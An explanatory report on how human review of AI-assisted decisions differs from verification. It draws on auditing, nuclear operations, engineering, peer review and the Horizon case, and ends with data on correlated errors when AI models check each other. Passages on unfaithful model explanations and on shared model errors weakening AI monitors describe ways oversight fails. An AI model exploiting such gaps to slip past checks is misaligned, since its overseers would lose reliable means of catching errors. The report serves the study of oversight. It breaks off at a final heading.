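# Human review as a substitute for verification of automated and AI-assisted decisions

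## What a reviewer checks and what a verifier checks

In human review of AI, a person looks at a finished output and accepts, changes or rejects it. Organisations rely on it where software helps decide who gets a loan, a benefit payment or a job interview, and many laws treat it as a safeguard. Verification means establishing that an output is right, using evidence independent of that output. People confuse the two partly because the same employee can do both, but someone can review an output carefully without verifying anything about it.

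In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a lender for a loan. The lender's AI system reads her application, calculates that repayments on all her debts would take up 42% of her monthly income, and recommends refusal because the lender's limit is 40%. An employee opens the case, reads the recommendation and approves it, and the lender sends the refusal. AI regulation calls the lender the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions. The employee is the human in the loop, because the refusal cannot take effect until a person approves it.

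Suppose that the applicant earns £4,200 a month but someone typed £2,400. Her repayments would come to £1,000, which is 42% of the typed figure but 24% of the true one, so she should have had the loan. Other faults could have led to the same refusal. The software might have a faulty rule that counts all of a mortgage she shares with her sister, when the lender's policy is to count half. It might have a systematic bias that discounts self-employed applicants' income far more heavily than their repayment history justifies. Or the result might be obviously absurd, with repayments at 4,200% of income. A reviewer's approval looks the same in the file whichever of these happened.

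A signature also looks the same whether or not the employee read anything. Approving an output without examining it is rubber-stamping. Automation bias, a subtler problem with a large experimental literature, is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or its lack of one, instead of checking for oneself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a human had the final say. Laws try to rule out such cases by requiring meaningful human review, though their wording differs. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a lender cannot tell from a signature whether it has met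 the standard, because the signature doesn't show what the review changed.

### Five ways to check the refusal

At minimum, the employee can read the output. This catches the 4,200% and any recommendation that contradicts something the employee already knows about the applicant. It will not catch £2,400, because that is an ordinary salary.

Many systems also give reasons, and reading these can help a reviewer catch a few more errors. If the screen shows "income £2,400", an employee who has spoken to the applicant may question the figure, and one who knows the mortgage policy may think the debt total looks high. The value of such reasons depends on where they come from. With a system built for a single task, analysts can vary the inputs and measure which of them changed the score. A large language model generates its explanation the same way it generates the rest of its text. In *Why Public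 Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, an analysis centred on policing, Relins and Birks (2026) cite experiments in which models' step-by-step reasoning frequently did not reflect the factors that had determined the answer. They argue that a professional who reads a risk summary and its justification cannot know whether the justification is the real basis or a plausible story produced afterwards. In either case, the explanation is another output of the system under review, so reading it does not amount to verification.

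Primary evidence means records about a case that exist apart from the system's output, such as a payslip or a medical file. An employee who compares the figure on the screen with the payslip finds the typing error in seconds, and has then verified an input. The same kind of comparison doesn't reveal the error in the shared mortgage case. The payslip and the mortgage statement both match the record, because the fault lies in what the software does with correct figures. An employee who checks each number on the screen against a document can also miss a fact that never reached the screen.

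Independent reproduction means doing the work again from the same inputs without seeing the first result, then comparing the two. A colleague receives the application, the supporting documents and the lending policy, but no recommendation, and works out the ratio. The colleague counts half the mortgage and gets a lower figure than the first result, so somebody checks the software. The work has to start from the payslip, because a colleague who starts from the database entry of £2,400 will reproduce the mistake. If the lender's written policy is wrong, two people who follow it correctly will get the same wrong answer.

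A mismatch does not show which side is wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which studies software written by AI agents, reports that raw independent evidence blocked some correct programs, almost always because the tests were invalid. The paper therefore proposes showing a person which tests are in dispute and why, rather than just a verdict of "block". For the lender, this means that someone has to resolve the disagreement using the documents before either answer is treated as correct.

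Reproduction also takes a lot of work, and Relins and Birks build an argument on this. They write that reviewing a risk score is workable because the reviewer doesn't have to check the system's workings, only add context the system lacks and decide whether the score makes sense in light of it. When the system writes the whole analysis, the reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the correct analysis or deriving it, and then the machine has saved no labour. They call human-in-the-loop oversight of such work incoherent because it promises both the time savings and the safeguard. This seems somewhat too strong, since a reader can check a quoted figure against its source without redoing the analysis around it, and a lender can reproduce one case in fifty. But checking figures does not reveal what a summary left out, and the other forty-nine applicants still get only an ordinary review.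 The argument also implies that the reviewer of a risk score was never verifying it.

System validation means testing a whole system against cases with known answers, before and during use. Testing lending software on several thousand past applications can show that it mishandles joint mortgages or underrates the self-employed, which no reader of one file could see. But the known answers are incomplete, because the lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid and never finds out whether the people it refused would have. The problem is worse for open-ended outputs. Relins and Birks note that a narrow system has a fixed standard of correctness, so testers can calculate its error rate and break it down by group, whereas a written analysis often has no agreed standard to test against.

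The value of a test depends on who runs it and what it covers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* recommends that organisations treat a builder's own tests as aids to development, not as evidence for release, and a lender could treat a vendor's accuracy figures the same way. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a design for licensed outside bodies that would assess AI systems. Under this design, a finding would apply only within the uses, conditions and limitations stated in the verification record, and only to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer or a model family in general. A validation on salaried borrowers would therefore give the lender no evidence about self-employed ones.

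| What the lender does | Implausible result | Wrong input | Faulty rule | Systematic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the output | Catches it | Only if the figure looks odd | Misses it | Misses it |
| Reads the output and the explanation | Catches it | Only if the explanation shows the figure and it looks odd | Sometimes, if the explanation shows the real rule | Rarely |
| Compares with primary evidence | Catches it | Catches it, if the records are sound | Only if the reviewer also applies the policy afresh | Misses it |
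| Reproduces the work independently | Catches it | Catches it, if the work starts from original documents | Catches it, unless the written policy has the same fault | Only over many cases, and only if the people doing the work do not share the bias |
| Validates the system | Shows how often it happens | Misses it in the individual case | Catches it, if the test cases bring the rule into play | Catches it, given enough known outcomes for each group |

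The rows run roughly from weak to strong. Validation, however, gives the best evidence about the system but hardly any about the woman with the mistyped salary, because a system with a very low error rate will still refuse her.

### Getting the same answer twice

Suppose she complains, and the lender runs her application through the system again. The result is 42% and a refusal, identical to the original. The lender now has good reason to think that the process ran as recorded: the stored inputs, put through the stored version of the software, do lead to the stored result. That is worth having if anyone alleges that an employee tampered with the file. It has no bearing on whether the refusal was right, because £2,400 went in both times. (With some AI models, for technical reasons, a re-run may not return the same output at all.)

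Asking a model to check its own work has the same problem. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that self-verification methods, such as sampling several answers and looking for agreement, cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. If the model misreads joint mortgages the same way every time, ten runs will agree on the wrong answer.

The same paper separates correctness from accountability. It argues that even if an AI system could verify its outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. This is the best argument for the employee's approval. The applicant gains someone who is accountable for the refusal, and the lender cannot blame the software. But the employee is accountable for the refusal whether it was right or wrong, so a name in the file is no evidence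 of whether it was right.

### How auditors and nuclear operators draw the lines

Auditors have separate words for most of these acts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, defines them in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. In the loan case, asking the employee "did you look at this properly?" is inquiry, opening the payslip is inspection, and writing to the employer for the salary figure is confirmation. Dividing £1,000 by £2,400 is recalculation, which tests only the arithmetic, so the faulty refusal would pass. Working the case through again is reperformance, which the standard describes as "independent execution" of procedures that company staff originally performed. This is the same as independent reproduction as defined above, except that the auditor may know the first result.

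The PCAOB also grades evidence by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is better than a copy. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. A lender makes this mistake when it responds to doubts about its reviewer by adding a second reviewer who reads the same screen.

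The PCAOB's *AS 2201* ranks ways of testing whether a company's internal checks work. From least evidence to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of relevant documentation, and re-performance. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a check is effective. The ranking concerns checks on financial reporting and wasn't written with AI in mind, but a human reviewer of AI outputs is also an internal check, and the question of whether the check works is the same.

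Managers in large companies review figures and sign them off. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), PCAOB staff told auditors that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" about whether the review is effective. An auditor has to find out what the manager compared with what, how large a difference would have triggered an investigation, and what happened when one appeared. The staff also suggested pairing manual reviews that use system-generated data with controls over the completeness and accuracy of that data. This suggestion applies to the loan employee's review, which uses only system-generated data.

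In accounting, "review" is a technical term for a weaker check than an audit. Under the PCAOB's *Interim Financial Information*, a since-replaced standard for quarterly figures, an accountant's review consisted mainly of asking questions and looking for implausible relationships between numbers. The accountant did not have to inspect records or corroborate the answers. Investors could look up what such a review covered, but a loan applicant who reads that "a member of our team reviewed your case" cannot look up what that review involved.

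Deployers that want more than sign-offs often track the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, according to *Human review*, part of its AI audit guidance. The rate is hard to interpret on its own, because an employee who overrides none of 500 recommendations may be rubber-stamping them or may be working with a very good system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and calls for case reviews and records of the time reviewers spend, alongside the figures. Only a comparison with the right answers would show whether the overrides were improvements. To help test this, the ICO suggests giving reviewers deliberately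 misleading information and seeing how they respond.

The US Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear facilities, distinguishes more clearly than accountants do between checks in which the second person works alone and checks in which they don't. In peer checking, a technique in the department's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), a colleague stands beside the operator and confirms each step before and while the operator takes it. In independent verification, a second person comes afterwards, separately, and determines the state of the equipment by examining it. The department's *DOE-STD-1036-93* (1993) gives the reason: any operator can make a mistake, but two operators are unlikely to make the same one independently. This reasoning no longer holds if the second operator takes a cue from the first. The department's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview*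 (2014) therefore has assessors look at whether independent verifications are "truly performed independently", and treats concurrent dual verification, in which two people check at the same time, as a separate technique. The employee who approves the loan refusal is much closer to a peer checker than to an independent verifier, because they saw the recommendation before forming any view of the case.

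### Rochia's charge against AI governance

Manuel Rochia, a former compliance officer at France's public finance directorate, argues in *Don’t Trust. Verify* (2026) that AI governance "has largely collapsed the distinction" that these professions keep. He writes that human-in-the-loop rules mandate review but rarely verification. He attributes this to fluent AI outputs that arrive in a form that invites acceptance, and to time pressure, under which analysts judge whether an answer looks right. He adds that institutions reward analysts who approve quickly over those who stop to question the method.

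This is a practitioner's essay with an invented example and no survey of governance rules, so "largely" is his impression. The ICO's guidance offers some support for it. The guidance uses "human review" to cover both the reviewer who overrides decisions and the sampling plans, target accuracy rates and error tolerances that would ordinarily be called system validation. Although the ICO asks for more than a glance at the output, a company could truthfully say that it carries out "human review" and mean either activity.

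Rochia defines verification differently from this report. For him, verifying an output means examining the process that produced it: whether the inputs were appropriate, which assumptions and alternatives went into the reasoning, and what constraints limited the system's conclusions, including any that the vendor set and never documented. His test is whether an organisation could reconstruct the analysis if a regulator or a court challenged it. Independent reproduction requires none of this. The colleague who reworks the loan case from the payslip does not need access to the model, and could show that the refusal was wrong without learning why the system recommended it.

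The two approaches can also give different results. An examiner might trace the refusal through every step, find each one documented and reasonable, and miss the incorrect salary because it looked like any other entry in the record. Rochia's examination includes the inputs, so a thorough examiner would catch the error, but only by comparing the record with primary evidence, the payslip. A colleague's fresh calculation might also match the system's result only because two errors in the system cancelled out, and the lender would then have a correct decision that it could not defend. Rochia concedes that most AI outputs do not expose the process he wants examined, and that deployers mostly cannot fix this. If a lender bought its system from a vendor, redoing the case from the documents is often the only strong check on an individual refusal that it can do without the vendor's help.

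## Why review came to stand in for verification

Long before AI, auditors, engineers, scientists and courts had to decide how much checking a piece of work needs before other people rely on it. Each came to accept something weaker than verification for ordinary purposes, usually for sensible reasons. Auditing is the clearest case, because one fraud made the profession partly reverse its acceptance of weaker checks.

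### Auditors and the missing drugs

In the nineteenth century, an auditor of a small British company could check every entry in the books against a receipt or an invoice. As companies grew, this became too expensive, so auditors tested a selection of entries and relied on the company's own controls for the rest. English judges required even less checking of physical stock. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, a manager had overstated the mill's stock for years, and the auditors had copied the figure from a certificate he signed. The Court of Appeal found the auditors not liable. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and Lord Justice Lindley held that taking stock was no part of an auditor's duty.

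American auditors were still relying on managers' certificates in the 1930s, when a fraud was exposed at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. In a confidential summary of the case for its members, the American Institute of Accountants (1939) reported that the company's 1937 balance sheet showed about $70 million in stock and customers' debts, of which about $19 million did not exist. The company's president and several accomplices had invented a trade in crude drugs, using five Canadian suppliers, a sales agency and a private bank that were all dummy organisations.

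The auditors checked the paperwork thoroughly, spending 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They checked customers' balances against the ledgers, charges against invoices and shipping notices, and drug prices against those in trade journals. At least two company officials signed for the quantity and condition of the stock. TIME's *ACCOUNTING* column reported that after the fraud was discovered, a man from the audit firm, Price, Waterhouse, exclaimed that the fictitious department was "the best-run department in the business". Its records matched because the same group had forged them all.

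The auditors did not inspect the drugs, although until 1935 the company claimed to keep them in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where an auditor could have asked to see them. They also did not write to the customers. They suggested doing so to the president, who asked them not to. They decided it was unnecessary because the accounts showed large payments after the year end, but the evidence for those payments was also forged.

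These auditors had asked some third parties for confirmation, which is what the case is usually said to teach auditors to do. The five suppliers posted confirmations of the stock directly to the auditors' offices, but the confirmations were forged, and a confirmation is independent evidence only if its sender is independent. At the hearings, lawyers for the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), therefore asked whether auditors should find out for themselves that a client's trading partners exist.

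Later in 1939 the Institute adopted rules under which auditors would observe stock counts and confirm debts with the debtors, wherever this was practicable and the sums mattered. In a 501-page report on the case, the SEC (1940) concluded that the audits had largely followed the procedures of the day, and blamed the uninquiring way the auditors carried them out. Price, Waterhouse repaid more than half a million dollars in fees. Auditors kept sampling rather than going back to checking every entry, but they added direct contact with the goods and the debtors because documents had proved too easy to fake.

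### What an engineer's seal certifies

American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer seals finished plans to take responsibility for them. The seal certifies that the engineer controlled the work while it was being done, not just that an expert has looked the plans over. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers bars members from signing any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". Engineers call the offence plan stamping, and a careful reading of a stranger's drawings does not excuse it.

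Sometimes the engineer in charge dies or changes jobs before the plans are final. The model rules of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, to which the state licensing boards belong, allow a successor to seal the plans only after redoing the professional work, including the calculations and the research into building codes. The successor can reuse the drafting but must be able to show, if asked, that they redid the rest. This comes close to independent reproduction, except that the successor may see the earlier results.

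The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows why calculation matters. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced one set of hanging rods with two, which doubled the load on a connection beneath the upper walkway. The structural engineers' firm stamped the drawings as reviewed, but nobody recalculated the connection. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the engineers. The signatures made it easy to establish who was responsible after the collapse, but they had not ensured that anyone checked the connection beforehand.

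Whether an AI system's design counts as prepared under an engineer's direction and control is debatable. An engineer who sets the loads, chooses the method and works through the calculations can fairly claim that it does. An engineer who receives a complete design and finds it plausible is in the same position as a successor engineer taking over someone else's work, and the rules do not accept review in that case. Much of AI governance still requires a signature but no longer requires that the signer directed and controlled the work.

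### Referees who do not rerun the work

Scientific journals send a manuscript to a few specialists, usually unpaid, who judge it from the text. These reviewers seldom repeat the experiment or rerun the analysis, which could take months. They also miss many errors in the text itself. In a 2008 study, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each paper they gave to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers reported fewer than three of the nine on average.

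Large projects have since redone work that had passed peer review. In a study published in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies with new participants. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repeats. A failed repeat doesn't prove the first result wrong, because either study can mislead by chance and the participants differed. But a gap that large is hard to explain if peer review established that findings were right.

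Repeating an experiment on new people is a stricter test than independent reproduction, which starts from the same inputs. The economists Chang and Li came closer to independent reproduction in 2015, when they tried to obtain the main results of 67 economics papers from the original data and code. They succeeded with 22 without the authors' help. Missing files were the most common obstacle, so the result mostly shows how many papers nobody outside the original team could have checked.

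Published results are easier to reproduce when journals require authors to hand over their files. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reran the analyses in 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals and got the published numbers in more than 85% of cases. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Many of those errors were in code that ran and returned the published answer, so a rerun alone would not have exposed them.

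Editors use referees to choose among submissions and to improve the ones they print. A referee who spots a confused argument or a missing control is useful even if nobody checks the numbers, and editors never promised that refereeing would verify results. Problems start when readers take "peer-reviewed" to mean that somebody has confirmed the result. Some fields now add verification. Since 2019 the American Economic Association has had a data editor whose team reruns authors' code before publication, and mathematicians have begun to move from referees to software that checks proofs.

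### Officials who sign what others prepared

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In 1936, in the first of several decisions called *Morgan v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could collect and analyse the evidence, but the official who decided had to consider it.

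Wallace testified about how he had reached his decision. According to the Court's 1938 opinion, he had "dipped into" the enormous record from time to time, read the agents' briefs and talked to his staff. The Court assumed that this was enough, but struck the order down because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. In 1941 it said that lawyers should not have questioned Wallace about his reasoning at all. Courts do not examine how a judge reached a judgment, and the justices thought officials deserved the same respect.

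American courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume that officials have properly done their duty unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Under the two rules together, officials have a duty to consider the evidence, but outsiders can rarely test whether they did. Judges have allowed exceptions, for instance after a strong showing of bad faith, and the rules have a practical defence, since senior officials would otherwise spend much of their time as witnesses. But the presumption developed for officials whose staff had worked through the evidence. An official who signs an AI system's draft after twenty seconds can invoke it even if no person has done that work.

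### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts later came to presume that machines, too, work properly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of evidence unless the party using them showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The minister's foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a presumption that "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

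The old rule had not required much verification either, but the prosecution still had to produce someone to vouch for the computer. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's computer was working properly. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) argues that the Law Commission went wrong by reasoning from simple devices such as breath testers. A breath tester does one job, and a technician can check it against a sample of known strength, but nobody can check a national accounting network that way.

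The Post Office ran such a network, called Horizon, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of convictions at more than 900. Mason explains that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known faults, and the subpostmasters could see only their own screens and receipts. The High Court did not find that bugs had caused false shortfalls until 2019, after experts examined the system in a civil case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

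The presumption was not the only cause. DIGIT reported that the government attributes the injustices to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This is fair but incomplete, because the presumption determines who loses when nobody has examined the system. In these cases that was the defendant, who had the least access to the system.

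Reform has moved slowly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on a proposal to cover evidence that software generates, including AI outputs, but to exclude breathalyser readings and anything a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. PROBabLE Futures (2025) instead proposed three tiers of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a milder version that would have admitted computer evidence if it was unchallenged, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament records that the minister indicated she would address the problem through rules of procedure, and Chakrabarti then withdrew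 the proposal. In the same debate Lord Arbuthnot reported the minister's summary of foreign law, according to which German systems must pass formal tests before a court can rely on their output.

The main objection to reform is the burden it would create. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee, which writes the procedural rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked. It approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had pressed for reform. According to the meeting's agenda, the changes aim to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which would leave the presumption in place. The committee signed a new set of rules in June, and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention computer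 evidence.

### Which of the old reasons hold for AI

In all these histories, full verification would have cost too much, whether that meant checking every entry at McKesson & Robbins or repeating every experiment in a psychology journal. AI makes the problem worse in one way, because the system produces far more cases and a person still takes as long to redo each one. But some checks now cost very little. The lender in the earlier example could have separate software recalculate every applicant's debt ratio from the payslips. Expense is now a weak reason to rely on a reader where a written rule fixes the right answer, though it is still a good reason for long written analyses, where even two competent people may disagree.

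The people who accepted reviewed work could also usually question whoever had produced it. A referee can write to an author, and Wallace could call in his staff. Answers to such questions were never strong evidence, as the president of McKesson & Robbins proved, and auditing standards still rank inquiry last. But a trained person remembers doing the work and has a licence or a reputation to lose. A machine "can't be cross examined", according to the Daily Journal article *You can't cross examine a machine*. A language model will reply to questions, but its replies, like its explanations, are only more output. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues) cites experiments in which models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often did worse. In other tests it cites, ranges that models gave as 99% certain contained the true answer only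 65% of the time. The models dated from around 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

Reviewers also used to know what mistakes to expect, because they had made them. The lender's £2,400 in place of £4,200 is a typist's error, and a supervisor who has typed up hundreds of applications might think of swapped digits. Experience with human colleagues is less help with AI, which can fail in ways they don't. A careless author gets a page number wrong, but in a test that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-4 made up 28.6% of its references when assisting with medical literature reviews. They also cite work in which changing only the format of a question moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Reviewers can learn how a system tends to fail, but the vendor may replace the model before they have done so, and relying on the system can dull the skill they began with. *AI Efficiency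 Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers grew worse at noticing even obvious errors.

The remaining reason for review is that a signature establishes who is responsible. Of all the reasons, this one still applies best when an AI does the work instead of a person, because a lender can put an employee's name on an AI's recommendation as easily as on a clerk's.

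### Responsibility without control

Some defenders of human review base their whole case on having a person sign the decision. They argue that this gives a loan applicant someone to hold accountable, which would make review worth having even if it never caught an error. Someone who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to stop it when in doubt, so responsibility may improve accuracy indirectly. The argument has force, and much of the law on automated decisions depends on it. It also makes complaints that reviewers miss errors irrelevant.

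Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gave the best-known reply in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because a light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close it. Many early accounts blamed the accident on operator error.

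Horizon fits her description closely, although it involved no AI. Subpostmasters had to sign off their branch accounts at the end of each period, using figures from Horizon, a system they could neither inspect nor correct. Their signatures made them answerable for its errors, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. Some who could not explain a shortfall declared that the books balanced so that they could keep trading, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting.

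Other cases are less one-sided. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and declined to charge the company. Federal investigators found serious failings in Uber's software and safety practices, and also found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. She had some control and did not use it, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that almost always drove itself, and people do that job badly. There was some basis for blaming her, but it did little to correct the decisions that had put her in that position.

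If Elish is right, people can still be held responsible, but they shouldn't be chosen by how close they were to the output. The engineers' rules offer a better test, because engineers answer for plans they directed or have worked through again. Spatola makes a related point about public agencies, where an official can remain responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine's output. An employee with three minutes, one screen and a target for cases closed would fail the engineers' test. The lender chose the software, set the target and decided whether anyone would open the payslips, so most of the responsibility for a wrong refusal belongs with the lender. Unlike the employee, it can also pay for better checks.

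## How much a second check adds, in numbers

A lender that decides to pay for better checks has to work out what each kind would buy. A second check is worth more if the checker is seldom wrong. It is also worth more if the checker's mistakes fall on different cases from the machine's, a condition that people tend to assume. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write that developers who use one AI model to check another almost never test it. They use a standard formula for the probability that both parties are wrong about the same case:

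P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of cases the machine gets wrong, and p₂ is the share the checker gets wrong. Their product, p₁p₂, is the share both would get wrong by chance. The correlation between the two sets of errors is ρ (rho). It is 0 when a machine error makes a checker error no more or less likely, and it rises as more of the errors fall on the same cases. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and it converts ρ into a share of cases.

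Suppose the lender's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them (500) wrong, and a checker gets 10% wrong. If the errors are independent, the checker is also wrong about a tenth of those 500, so 50 errors remain. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 3.27% of all cases to the overlap, and about 377 errors remain. The checker is right 90% of the time in both situations, so a lender that measured only the checker's accuracy would see no difference.

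| Correlation ρ | Machine errors that survive | Correct decisions the checker disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 |
| 0.1 | 115 | 885 |
| 0.25 | 213 | 787 |
| 0.5 | 377 | 623 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 500 | 500 |

The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because the checker makes twice as many errors as the machine, so the two sets of errors can't match exactly. The maximum is 0.69, where the checker misses every error the machine makes.

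If their errors are independent, the machine and the checker disagree about 1,400 cases (right-hand column), and the machine is right in 950 of them. If the checker's answer replaced the machine's, the lender would have the checker's 1,000 errors instead of the machine's 500. The figure of 50 therefore assumes that somebody settles every disagreement correctly, which would take 700 hours at half an hour each.

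The example also treats all errors as equally serious and assumes yes-or-no decisions. Two wrong yes-or-no answers always match, whereas two wrong figures for a debt ratio might differ and reveal the error. The checker's 10% is a round number, and experiments have measured how many errors human reviewers catch.

It also doesn't show where the correlation comes from. A checker who sees the machine's answer may be swayed by it, but their errors can correlate even if the checker never sees it, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1,000 of the applications are hard. The machine gets 400 of these wrong, plus 100 of the 9,000 easy ones, and the checker gets 550 hard ones and 450 easy ones wrong. The machine is still wrong 5% of the time overall and the checker 10%, and within each group their errors are independent. Yet about 225 machine errors now get past the checker instead of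 50, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.27. Hiding the machine's answer from the checker is worth doing, but it would not remove this kind of correlation.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into the problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system acts on the majority's output. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The argument for the method assumed that the teams' mistakes were independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

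In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

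Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because in the preliminary analysis each one appeared at both universities. Some of the faults were ordinary oversights. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied a single small program. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

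Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, and the most common fault was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from several vendors made this mistake in all three languages.

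A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This may overstate the usual benefit, because one bad program produced more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs would outvote it. Voting doesn't remove errors that most of the programs share, so when two of the three had the circle fault, the majority answer was wrong.

### AI models that check each other

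A model costs much less than a person, so developers now routinely have one model grade or monitor another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that models' errors correlate, especially when the models share a developer or architecture. The correlation was also higher among more accurate models. If a lender buys the two best models it can find and has each check the other, they will make fewer errors, but when both are wrong they are more likely to give the same wrong answer, which comparing them will not reveal.

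Gorbett and colleagues measured both terms of the formula. They had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that this happened with 13.3% of the false statements. Independent errors would have produced 9.3%, and a correlation of about 0.25 accounted for the other four percentage points.

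Picking a checker from a different family of models is the obvious remedy, but it did little to reduce shared errors in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared errors did not fall. The same drop in correlation would help the lender more, cutting the surviving errors from about 285 to 220, partly because its machine and checker are more accurate and chance accounts for less of the overlap in their errors. But these correlations are not a sound basis for the lender's own calculations, because the models judged short, fixed statements with any step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, and the figures cover false statements only.

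A lender can look for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both answer no to the first and yes to the second, the check misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

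A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models on grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The vendor had warned that this model might read negation too literally, but language models instructed to watch for negation repeated the errors too. Some of these may not be errors, since the paper lists disagreement among the human raters as a possible cause. More judges of the same type also add little. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

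### A minute on every case, or half an hour on a few

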